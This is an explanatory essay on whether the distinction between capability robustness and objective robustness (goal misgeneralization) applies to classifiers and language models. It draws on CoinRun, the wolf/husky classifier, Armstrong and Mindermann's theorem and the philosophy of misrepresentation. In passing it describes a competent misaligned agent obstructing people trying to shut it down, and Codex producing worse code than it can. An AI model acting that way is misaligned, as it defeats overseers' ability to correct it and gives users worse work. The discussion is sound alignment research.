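# Capability robustness and objective robustness outside reinforcement learning

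## What separates a system that lacks ability from one that pursues the wrong goal?

A machine-learning system has capability robustness if it still acts competently in conditions unlike those of its training, whatever goal it pursues. It has objective robustness if, in those conditions, it still pursues the goal its designers intended. AI safety researchers drew this distinction in 2019 and 2020 for agents, which take a series of actions in an environment, and later work tested it on agents trained with rewards. By contrast, an image classifier returns a label, a language model returns text and a video generator returns frames, and it is unclear whether any of them has a goal.

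Training adjusts the numbers inside a system until its outputs score well by some measure, called the training objective (older texts call it the base objective). For a classifier, the measure is usually a loss, which grows with the system's mistakes on labelled examples. For an agent, it is usually a reward, a score for what the agent does or brings about. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains with rewards. It produces a policy, a rule that takes what the agent observes and returns its next action. The intended objective is what the designers want the system to do. The two objectives can differ from the start, as when a designer rewards something easy to count instead of what matters. Even when they agree on every training example, the system can still go wrong in situations that training didn't include, because it was never scored on them.

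Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system is trained on and those it receives in use, and it can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in a well-known collection of newsgroup posts. It was right on 94.0% of held-out posts from the same collection, but on only 57.3% of 1,638 web pages split evenly between the two subjects, where guessing would average 50%. The posts contained header lines and author names that revealed the subject, and those clues did not carry over to the web pages. After the team removed many of them by hand and retrained the classifier, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the original posts and rose to 69.0% on the web pages.

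### One scale or two

Robustness is usually measured by how much of its score a system keeps after the shift, which gives a single number. The first newsgroup classifier lost almost 37 points and the cleaned one almost 20, so the cleaned one is more robust by this measure. Mikulik (2019) argued in *2-D Robustness* that a single number hides the difference between two kinds of failure. The note grew out of work on mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that themselves search for actions that do well by some internal objective. In a new situation, such a model can score badly on the training objective because it breaks, or because it still competently achieves something other than what training selected for. Mikulik proposed replacing the single scale with two axes, one for something like capabilities and the other for something like alignment.

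When capability robustness and objective robustness are measured on separate scales, extra capability robustness helps only as far as the right objective comes along with it, whereas on a single scale more robustness is always good. Mikulik gives the example of an agent that people are trying to shut down. A capable enough agent with the wrong objective might get in their way, but only if its abilities carry over to that situation. For some systems, then, Mikulik would prefer total confusion in new conditions to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. The argument relies heavily on the system being able to act, and it is much less clear what it means for a system that only labels photographs.

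The single scale has a clear metric, the gap between performance before and after the shift. Mikulik acknowledged that the two axes had no obvious grounding in anything measurable, and recommended them only as an intuitive framing.

Evan Hubinger defined capability robustness and objective robustness in 2020. Both definitions use the behavioural objective, the goal that a system's behaviour appears to pursue. Hubinger identifies it as the objective that would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers from behaviour a reward that would explain it. An agent is capability robust if it does well by its behavioural objective even in new conditions. It is objective robust if the best possible policy for that behavioural objective would do nothing bad as measured by the training objective.

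The reference to a best possible policy is there to exclude mistakes. The question is whether an agent that pursued the apparent goal perfectly would do well on the training objective. If it would, and the real agent does badly anyway, the fault lies in its abilities. This test requires the observer to identify the behavioural objective. Critics soon pointed out that, read literally, the definitions don't distinguish the two properties, because any behaviour is optimal for some objective.

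The standard example of a capable system pursuing the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to cross levels full of enemies and obstacles, with a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still made its way competently to the end of the level and mostly ignored the coin. If it had died on the way or got stuck, that would have counted as a failure of capability. To check what the agent was heading for, the researchers made the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

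Langosco and colleagues called this failure goal misgeneralization, a name that has replaced the older "objective robustness failure", partly to distinguish it from reward misspecification. In reward misspecification, the designer writes down the wrong reward and the system scores highly on it while doing something nobody wanted. In CoinRun, the agent was rewarded for collecting coins, as the designers intended, but it scored badly on that reward.

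### Wolves, huskies and snow

Something similar can happen without any reward. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, and in the training photographs every wolf stands in snow and every husky stands on grass. In the test photographs, the wolves stand on grass and the huskies in snow. With equal numbers of each animal, three simple rules would score as follows.

| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
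|---|---|---|
| Identify the animal | 100% | 100% |
| Answer "wolf" if there is snow, "husky" if not | 100% | 0% |
| Guess | 50% | 50% |

Snow is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right output in training but not in general. The animal rule and the snow rule both fit the training set perfectly, so it cannot distinguish between them. This is usually called underspecification. Which rule the classifier learns depends on what its design and the training procedure make easy to learn. As in CoinRun, the specification contains no error, since every training photograph has the correct label.

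A classifier that had learned nothing would get about half the test photographs right. The snow rule gets every one wrong, which it can do only by detecting snow without fail in combinations of animal and background that were not in its training data. Its accuracy is the worst in the table, 50 points below chance, even though it does something well.

The example comes from a real experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They picked 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, ran them through the early layers of an existing image-recognition network, and trained a simple two-way classifier on the output. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The team then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate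 students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

Ten of the 27 students said they trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a cue it might be using. After the researchers showed them which parts of each image had driven the prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The study used a rigged classifier and 27 people, so it can't show how often networks learn such rules in practice. It does suggest that people can learn little about a classifier's rule from a handful of outputs, even if they know what a spurious cue is. The rule was also harder to spot in the students' photographs than in the table above, because most of the photographs still showed the animals in their usual places. To think of testing the classifier with every pairing reversed,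 someone would already have to suspect the snow.

### Systems trained without reward, and mixed cases

Image classifiers are the simplest systems for which the distinction is in doubt. Language models need more explanation because developers train them in stages. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order. In pretraining, developers train a model on enormous amounts of varied data to produce a base model. For text, the model learns to predict what comes next in a passage. Here, "pretrained language model" means a model that has had only this training. Supervised fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, which for a chat assistant typically consists of example answers worth imitating. In both stages, the model learns to match existing text, without a reward.

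Developers use reward afterwards, if at all. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they do not. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they base feedback on whether the output is correct, in tasks such as mathematics and programming.

Most chat models now in use have been trained partly by reinforcement learning, which makes them a mixed case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's reasoning models as learning to reason through reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), which covers a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, lists continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and a final stage of preference alignment. If a model like these competently does the wrong thing, the cause may lie in the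 rewarded part of its training, and then the vocabulary of reinforcement learning applies more or less as usual. Misbehaviour in a finished chatbot is therefore poor evidence about systems that never received a reward.

Researchers can examine the training stages separately in some open models. Xu and colleagues released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, for each of the main stages, so anyone can inspect how the model developed. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces the same for another open model, with checkpoints from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to reinforcement learning. A researcher who finds a suspicious error in the finished model can look for it in the checkpoint saved before any training on reward. If the error is already present, training on reward did not introduce it. Outsiders cannot make this check on closed models.

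Image and video generators used to be clearer examples than chatbots of systems trained without reward, but that is changing. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) extends reward training from language models to systems that generate images from written descriptions. Determining whether a particular generator was trained without reward therefore requires checking its training history, because the product name doesn't show this.

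### Outputs without an evident goal

Langosco and colleagues chose to study reinforcement learning partly because the distinction is easier to draw there. Capabilities correspond roughly to understanding how the environment works, and goals correspond roughly to the reward. In CoinRun, the difference is visible because the agent jumps over obstacles to reach the right-hand wall, but could have used the same jumps to reach the coin. They consider the two failures difficult to disentangle in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples.

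A classifier has a policy in the minimal sense that it takes in an observation and returns an output. But its output does not change the next photograph, and an observer cannot watch a series of steps converge on an outcome. A pretrained language model does produce long outputs, one piece of text at a time, but it is no clearer what they converge on, if anything.

The difficulty of telling these failures apart came up in the comments on *2-D Robustness*. One commenter asked for a failure of capability robustness that was not also a failure of objective robustness. A convincing answer described robots that plan by searching through possible movements. In new surroundings they often do badly because the search is too hard for their algorithm, even though they are still searching for the reward their designers wrote down. Because that reward is written down, one can compare the robots' behaviour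 with it. Another commenter had offered a classifier's mistake on a picture as a pure failure of capability, arguing that no optimiser was at work inside the classifier. The first commenter asked why it was not a failure of objective, if the objective was "classify pandas accurately". Both agreed that the label was wrong, but a wrong label does not show what goal, if any, produced it.

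## Can a goal be read off behaviour alone?

Hubinger's two definitions require a behavioural objective, which an observer can only infer from what the system does. In 2021, the CoinRun researchers argued that none of the obvious ways of inferring it separates failures of capability from failures of objective. Their argument applies even to agents trained with rewards, without extending the terms to classifiers.

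### How the distinction collapses

If an observer assumes that a system always acts as well as possible by its own goal, the observer can always find a goal that makes its behaviour the best choice. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), the paper that Mikulik's note grew out of, acknowledged that even bricks and bottle caps arguably have a behavioural objective in this sense. The bottle cap's objective gives 1 for doing what a bottle cap does and 0 for anything else. No system can fall short of a goal constructed this way. If a robot walks into a wall, the observer concludes that its goal was to walk into that wall. Failures of capability robustness therefore become impossible, and every bad result in new conditions counts as a failure of objective robustness.

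A goal of this kind also can't help predict what a system will do, because it only restates the system's policy. To write it down, an observer must already know what the system would do in every situation, and with that knowledge they don't need a goal to judge whether the system is safe.

The observer might instead measure ability against the training objective. That makes incompetence possible again, since a CoinRun agent that kept dying on the way to the coin would score badly. But an agent that pursued the coin perfectly would stay alive to reach it, so an observer who still infers goals from behaviour alone will also conclude that this agent's goal isn't the coin, and will count every failure of capability as a failure of objective too.

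An observer inferring a goal from behaviour can allow for mistakes. For example, someone who studies hard for an exam and fails it presumably wanted to pass. Allowing for mistakes brings the inferred goal closer to what the system is "trying" to do, and means the system can fail at it. But the observer then has to decide which behaviours are mistakes. If an agent runs past the coin to the end of the level, it may prefer the end of the level, or it may want coins but have a stubborn bias towards running right, and the observer would see the same behaviour in both cases.

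Limited evidence also makes a goal hard to infer. If the observer has seen only the training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" fit the behaviour equally well, and the observer cannot predict what the agent will do when the coin is somewhere else. More tests help. Langosco and colleagues ruled out some candidate goals by moving the coin and others by making the wall permeable, but they assumed that the agent was competent at whatever it was doing. No number of such tests would establish that assumption, and a theorem published before the CoinRun work explains why.

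### One policy, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an AI system could work out what people want by watching them, given that people are not perfectly rational. They assumed that the system already knows a person's policy, written π, for every possible state, so it has nothing more to learn from watching.

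The observer has to split this policy, π, into a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores every action in every state between −1 and 1. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function at all, some planner makes the pair fit. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that ignores the reward function it receives and always returns π. Behaviour on its own therefore rules out no goal whatever. Three pairs are especially easy to construct, and the paper calls them degenerate:

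- The indifferent planner, which returns π regardless, together with a reward of 0 for everything.
- The greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a reward function R<sub>π</sub> that gives 1 for the action π takes and 0 for any other. This is the bottle cap's goal again.
- The anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, together with −R<sub>π</sub>.

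All of this applies to the wolf and husky classifier that learned the snow rule. The states are photographs, the actions are the two labels, and the policy is to answer "wolf" if there is snow and "husky" if not. The table lists the three degenerate pairs. Its last row gives the pair that a person might propose after seeing the classifier fail when the backgrounds are swapped.

| Supposed goal | Supposed way of choosing a label | Verdict on the swapped photographs |
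|---|---|---|
| None (every label scores 0) | Follow the snow rule regardless | Nothing to fail at |
| 1 for the label that the snow rule gives, 0 for the other | Pick the higher-scoring label | Perfect competence, wrong goal |
| −1 for the label that the snow rule gives, 0 for the other | Pick the lower-scoring label | Total incompetence, wrong goal |
| 1 for naming the animal, 0 otherwise | Take snow as the mark of a wolf | Total incompetence, right goal |

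Every row predicts the same label for every photograph anyone could ever show the classifier. The verdicts differ completely.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't identify their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Given any pair that fits the behaviour, a short extra program can compute the policy and build a degenerate pair from it. So in any reasonable programming language, the degenerate pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also adds very little to the program's length, so a preference for simplicity can't even distinguish a person's goal from its exact opposite.

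They also argued that the explanations people find reasonable are more complex than the degenerate ones. This part is a conjecture, and it relies on human irrationality being messy. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. The toy classifier has no such irregularities. "Name the animal, but take snow as the mark of a wolf" is about as short as the rival explanations, so favouring the simplest one still doesn't identify the goal.

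People often agree when they judge one another's goals, so Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share what their paper calls normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone cannot supply them. Such assumptions are easy to make for animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are decent guesses for most animals in most situations, whereas researchers disagree about which drives a language model has, if any.

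In CoinRun, inferring a goal from behaviour probably depends mostly on the assumption that goals concern outcomes, such as reaching a coin or a wall, while running and jumping are general skills that could serve many goals. This excludes the bottle-cap kind of goal, which only lists actions. But a classifier's intended goal also only lists outputs. The developer wants the label "wolf" for wolves and "husky" for huskies, and the natural reward function for this gives 1 for the right label and 0 for the other. It has exactly the same form as R<sub>π</sub>, with the animal rule in place of the snow rule. Anyone who rejects the snow goal because it only lists outputs must reject the intended goal for the same reason.

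### Using more than behaviour

The commenter on *2-D Robustness* who offered planning robots as a pure failure of capability knew about this theorem and wasn't much concerned by it. The commenter replied that the theorem shows observers need additional assumptions, but that in practice they have additional information all the time. People can often tell incompetence from bad intentions in others, and researchers can investigate a model's failures by prompting or fine-tuning it.

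This is a good reply, though prompting and fine-tuning help in different ways. A prompt is just another input, so the response to it is part of the policy that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows in full. Fine-tuning goes beyond the theorem because it changes the system, which provides evidence about the mechanism that produced the policy. In both cases, the researcher must also assume that a small change can bring out an ability the system already has but cannot create one from nothing. Definitions that credit a system with an ability if brief fine-tuning brings it out rely on this assumption.

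If brief retraining on a few images of wolves on grass made the snow classifier accurate, that would suggest the network already contained most of what it needed to recognise wolves, which would count against the last row of the table. It would not show whether the classifier had a snow goal or no goal at all.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses another way of adding information, from Tom Everitt and colleagues. Their method uses controlled environments to estimate an agent's abilities, then compares the agent's behaviour on a task with the computed best behaviour those abilities would allow. A shortfall suggests that the agent isn't fully using its abilities for that task. The experimenter has to name the task in advance, so the method measures commitment to a known goal and doesn't discover an unknown one.

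Researchers can also vary the difficulty of a task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may fail consistently because it has limited ability, not because it lacks a goal. In its experiments, the agent's behaviour held up when the layout of a grid changed but the task stayed equally hard. Harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals did affect its behaviour. This pattern is informative about an agent that moves towards something, because the direction persists while the success rate depends on difficulty.

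A comparable test on the snow classifier would blur parts of the photographs. Blurring the animal would not change the predictions, but blurring the snow would ruin them. The researcher would learn that the classifier uses snow, but would still have to decide whether it detects snow instead of wolves or uses snow as a sign of wolves.

### Giving up the two boxes

The CoinRun researchers suggested placing robustness failures on a spectrum, from those in which abilities fail to carry over to those in which the "objective" fails to. They argued that the boundary is fuzzy but the ends are different enough for the spectrum to be useful. They admitted that one could describe their own agents as lacking a general ability to pursue coins, but they found it more natural to say that the agents had a robust ability to get through levels and the wrong objective.

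A spectrum works well for mixtures, such as an agent that heads for the wrong place and stumbles on the way. But the snow classifier isn't a mixture. It belongs at the competent end under one description and at the incompetent end under another, so placing it in the middle would be wrong under both.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, takes a more radical position, which the CoinRun researchers call the generalization-focused approach. Under the objective-focused approach, which they associate with Hubinger, developers have to specify an objective that would be good in every situation and then ensure that the model pursues it. Shah defines the task without mentioning goals. Developers have to get the behaviour they want on the training data, and then ensure that the model behaves acceptably on everything else. On this view, describing a model as having goals is useful when it helps to predict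 what the model will do in new conditions, and is otherwise unnecessary. Shah also expects performance to improve smoothly with more data, computing power and model capacity, without a clear divide between the two kinds of robustness.

This approach suits classifiers much better. A developer can ask how a network will label a wolf on grass without first asking what its goal is. However, prediction does not single out one goal. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a measure that counts a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming the system optimises for that goal predicts its behaviour. They ask how such a measure could distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants this particular piece of cheese, or from one that only wants to stave off hunger. They conclude that the measure describes how well a model fits a system, and is not an objective fact about the system. Shah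 can accept this, because the generalization-focused approach only requires a goal to be a useful description. But "capability failure" and "objective failure" then become labels for whichever description predicts better, and for the snow classifier all the rows of the table predict equally well.

The CoinRun researchers nevertheless kept both labels because, much like Mikulik, they thought a capable system with the wrong objective could do far more harm than an inept one.

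### Looking for a goal inside

Hubinger looks for a model's goal in its internal mechanism. Some trained models may contain a search process that considers possible actions and ranks them by an internal criterion. In such a model, the criterion is the goal, and the search can be good or bad at satisfying it. The planning robots have this structure, which is why their failures are easy to classify. *Risks from Learned Optimization* says that it may not make sense to attribute objectives to trained models in general, but that it does for models that run a search.

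This blocks the collapse argument for any system that runs such a search. But *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* uses image classifiers as examples of systems that don't. A designer optimises a bottle cap to keep water in, but the cap does no optimising itself. Similarly, training optimises an image network for low error, but the network is not, in general, an optimiser. The strongest defence of the distinction therefore doesn't cover systems like image classifiers, whose status is in doubt.

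Examining a classifier's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may not reveal its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. Neither this classifier nor a non-linear version did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode their goals directly, since very different weights can carry out the same task.

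The experiment supports only a weaker conclusion, that the weights have no obvious place where one can look up a goal. As they acknowledge, the probe could have failed because of the kind of classifier they used. Running each network on examples of both tasks would probably have revealed which task it had learned, so the difference existed even though the probe did not detect it.

### The older problem of misrepresentation

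Philosophers of mind ran into nearly the same difficulty decades ago, when they tried to explain how a brain state can be about something, and so can be wrong about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* begins with the crude causal theory, on which a mental state represents whatever causes it. Suppose you glimpse crumpled paper in the wind and take it for a cat. The paper caused your "cat" state, so on this theory the state represents cats or crumpled paper, and you made no mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* applies it to neural networks. If the activations for "horse" also respond to a cow seen at night, perhaps they mean "horse, or cow at night".

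As in the collapse argument, whenever the system seems to miss its goal, the observer redefines the goal to fit what the system did. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) gives the example of a frog that swallows a lead pellet. If the signal from the frog's eye means "fly", the signal is wrong, but if it means "dark moving patch", the signal is right and any error occurs at a later stage. By adding enough alternatives to the meaning, such as "fly or pellet", the observer can avoid ever attributing a mistake to the frog.

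The most popular solution is to define a thing's function by its history. A heart that has stopped pumping still has the function of pumping, because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped. Perhaps a brain state likewise represents what it has the function of detecting, even when it is wrong. Fred Dretske developed a theory of this kind and found a problem with it in ocean bacteria. These bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the oxygen-free sediment where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them will draw them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The magnets may have the function of detecting oxygen-free water, in which case they have made an error, or of detecting magnetic north, in which case they are working correctly.

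The wolf classifier is the same case, with snow in place of magnets. Dretske tried to solve the problem by requiring learning. He suggested that an organism that can keep discovering new signs of the same thing is tracking the thing itself, since no fixed list of signs covers everything it might come to use. Fodor objected that this needs a sharp line between the learning period, when a state is still acquiring its meaning, and the later period, when it can be wrong, and he questioned what would mark the end of learning.

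A classifier's learning has a definite end, because the developer stops training and freezes the weights. But freezing them also undoes Dretske's solution. The philosopher Barry Loewer pointed out that an organism can discover no new signs after its death, so its list of signs is complete at that point after all. A frozen classifier's list is complete from its first day of use.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander also appeal to history, but they disagree about what the frog's signal means. Millikan argues that the response helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food where the tongue landed, so the signal means "frog food" and responding to a pellet is an error. Neander focuses on what the visual system evolved to respond to. It cannot sense nutrition, so evolution cannot have selected it for responding to nutrition. On her view, the signal means something like "small, dark and moving",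 and responding to a pellet that fits this description is not an error.

### Does training history settle what "wolf" means?

Training resembles selection closely enough for these theories to apply. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes it as a form of artificial selection for low loss, except that mutations are random while training moves the weights in a direction that reduces the loss. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, on which behaviour succeeds when it produces the kind of outcome that helped create or reinforce the tendency to behave that way. On this account, learning from feedback is one of the processes that can create or reinforce such a tendency.

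The snow classifier was reinforced for agreeing with the label, but every photograph labelled "wolf" contained both a wolf and snow. Fodor thought that this sort of coincidence defeats the appeal to history altogether. He argued in *Against Darwinism* that natural selection of a mechanism that catches flies also selects one that catches "ambient black nuisances", if flies are the only ones around. The usual reply is that even when two features always occur together, only one of them may have caused the selection. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound at the same time, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive.

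This reply gives two answers for the classifier, because snow and wolves both played a causal role. Snow in the image, not the animal's shape, caused the network's output. So on Neander's theory, the output "wolf" would mean roughly "snow", and the classifier is right about every swapped photograph. But the output reduced the loss only because it matched a label that a person had chosen by looking at the animal. On Millikan's theory, there is a good case that the output means "wolf" and that every answer on the swapped photographs is wrong. Whether the classifier is competent at the wrong task or incompetent at the right one therefore depends on which theory of meaning is correct, and philosophers have not agreed on that.

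A second developer might use the same photographs to train a snow detector, labelling each picture 1 for snow and 0 for no snow, where the first developer used 1 for a wolf and 0 for a husky. The two training files are identical, so training with the same settings and the same random starting point produces identical networks. On the swapped photographs, the network's output is always wrong for the first developer's purpose and always right for the second's.

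A theory can distinguish these networks only if it traces their history past what the training program received, back to the labelling, when one person looked at the animals and the other at the ground. Some people will find it odd that two identical files could mean different things. Philosophers have a similar argument about Swampman, an imagined exact copy of a person that comes into existence with no past. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Shea accepts that such a creature would at first have no settled representational content.

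Dennett would find nothing odd about the two networks. His example is a vending machine that accepts American quarters and, once moved to Panama, accepts a Panamanian coin of the same size and metal. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but American quarters now count as fakes. Which coin the machine detects depends on what its owners use it for, and Dennett holds that there is no deeper fact about it. If he is right, the wolf classifier can definitely make an error relative to what its developer wanted, but there may be no fact about which goal the classifier itself had.

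The two developers' histories are identical only because snow and wolves always appeared together in their photographs. A single photograph of a wolf on grass would have made the histories differ, because the first developer would have marked it 1 and the second 0.

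## Which definitions apply to systems that are not trained by reward?

With a clear test, a developer can sort failures into the two kinds without settling what a network's output means. Four groups of researchers have written such tests since 2021. Langosco and colleagues wrote theirs for reinforcement learning. The other three tests also cover systems trained without reward, but they give conflicting results for the snow classifier.

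### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization when a system earns little reward in a new environment while still acting towards a goal. To decide whether it is acting towards a goal, they use a method from Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018). An observer can describe a system as a device, by listing the output it gives for each input, or as an agent, by naming the function it optimises. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from the system's behaviour alone, the probability that it is an agent.

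Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that the system goes through. Each candidate goal is a reward function R with a prior probability η<sub>agt</sub>(R), and each candidate device d has a prior probability η<sub>dev</sub>(d). Averaging over the candidates gives two numbers:

p<sub>agt</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>R</sub> p<sub>agt</sub>(τ | R) η<sub>agt</sub>(R)

p<sub>dev</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>d</sub> p<sub>dev</sub>(τ | d) η<sub>dev</sub>(d)

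The term p<sub>agt</sub>(τ | R) is the probability that something pursuing R would take the route τ. A common choice makes it proportional to exp(R(τ)), so that better routes are more likely but mistakes remain possible. When the reward is low, the system has the wrong goal if p<sub>agt</sub> is on average larger than the probability under the device description, and it has stopped acting capably if the device description fits better.

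Langosco and colleagues tried this on paths through a 20-by-20 grid. They generated the paths with simple rules, so they knew the right answers in advance. In the table, smaller numbers in the middle columns mean a better fit.

| Path | −log p<sub>agt</sub> | −log p<sub>dev</sub> | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Heads for the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
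| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Heads for the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method sorts these clean cases correctly, though the result depends heavily on how the researchers set up the two descriptions. The agents knew their position and could have any open square as a goal. The devices could react only to the kind of square directly ahead, which makes it hard for a device to take the shortest path to a distant square.

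The definition does not depend on how the system learned. The same calculation would apply to a network that learned to cross the grid by copying a person's moves. The definition does require reinforcement learning's description of the world, in which actions lead to new states and a reward function scores what happens. Under that description, a classifier's trajectory consists of one photograph and one label.

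The calculation can still be applied to the snow classifier, but the result is not useful. Either animal can appear with or without snow, so there are four kinds of photograph and 16 possible labelling rules. Suppose the candidate devices are these 16 rules, all equally likely, and the candidate goals are the 16 ways of awarding a point to one label for each kind of photograph. Each goal has exactly one best rule. The device and agent descriptions then fit any behaviour equally well, so the probability that the classifier is an agent stays at one half whatever it does.

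An observer could instead allow only two goals, naming the animal and naming the background. The snow rule would then have a probability of 1/2 under the agent description and 1/16 under the device description, so the classifier would be an agent with probability 8/9. But this result depends on the observer's choice of goals. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, even for agents, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

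### Capable of better

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, needed a definition for Codex, a language model that OpenAI trained to write computer programs. The usual informal definition calls a model aligned with a user if it intends to do what the user wants. As they point out, it is unclear to what extent a model like Codex intends anything. They therefore looked for conditions that an experiment could check. On their account, a model is misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, and it is capable both

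- of outputting A instead, and
- of distinguishing situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for misalignment. A footnote mentions further problems but doesn't describe them, for lack of space.

"Capable" includes abilities that the model has but does not normally show. A researcher can demonstrate such an ability by eliciting it with a prompt, by fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, or by editing the network directly, as long as the technique does not add the ability itself. The researcher can also find another task that the model performs and could not perform without the ability. This does not show that the model can use the ability on request. For example, a model might have to add two numbers internally to solve a larger problem and still be unable to report the sum when a user asks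 for it.

When the snow classifier is shown a husky in snow, A is "husky" and B is "wolf". The network can output "husky", since it does so for every photograph without snow. But to output it here for the right reason, it would have to recognise a husky, and it would need the same ability to distinguish the cases where the developer wants "husky" from those where the developer wants "wolf". The two conditions are therefore the same for the classifier. They are separate for Codex, because writing correct code and detecting that the user wants correct code are different skills.

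Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex was misaligned, because it wrote buggier code after buggy prompts than after good ones. They recognized that this could also be an ordinary robustness failure, in which a prompt is so unusual that the model can't write good code after it. They thought this unlikely to be a large factor, because such bugs are common in Codex's training data. The developer of the snow classifier can't discount a robustness failure on the same grounds, because no husky in the training photographs stood in snow.

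Chen and colleagues' conditions do not refer to the goal that the model pursues instead of the intended one. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem therefore does not apply to them, but the omission also makes them a poor test for goal misgeneralization. For example, a language model that picks its words partly at random will sometimes make a mistake it was capable of avoiding, and the conditions, read literally, count that mistake as misalignment.

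### Goals as tasks that a system already performs

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization for any learning system. The definition starts with a function f from inputs to outputs, which may be a classifier or an agent's policy. Training chooses the function's parameters θ using a score, s(f<sub>θ</sub>, D<sub>train</sub>), computed on the training data. Underspecification means that two parameter settings, θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub>, both score well in training but behave differently in the test. Chance, for example in the random starting values, can affect which setting the developer gets.

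To distinguish a wrong goal from other failures, they define two more terms:

- A model is capable of a task in some setting if a developer can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean writing a prompt or fine-tuning on a little data.
- A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if the model already does the corresponding task well there, without any tuning.

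Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The model does not need to have desires or represent a goal internally.

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a goal is a capability that a system shows without a developer having to tune it. This fits Rohin Shah's view that goals are a way of predicting behaviour, and it is why the definition extends easily to classifiers and language models, including one used as an example in the paper. Langosco and colleagues required only that an agent act towards some goal and earn little reward. Shah and colleagues also require it to be capable of the intended goal in the new setting; otherwise, its failure is one of capability.

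Shah and colleagues set three requirements for their examples. The model must behave well in training and badly in deployment. It must clearly keep some of its capabilities in deployment. It must also score close to the best possible on some non-trivial task, so that an observer can attribute a goal to it.

One of their agents shows both kinds of failure. It learned by reinforcement to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often accompanied by a bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles. It kept losing points, although it could observe its penalties and would usually have earned 0 or 1 by doing nothing.

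The three requirements are looser than the definition, because any visible skill satisfies the second requirement, while the definition requires the particular skills needed for the intended goal. The snow classifier meets all three requirements, since it detects snow perfectly and gets every swapped photograph wrong, and the paper lists the wolf and husky classifier as a case of goal misgeneralization. But the snow classifier meets the definition only if a little tuning would get it to name the animals.

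### The flight-booking assistant

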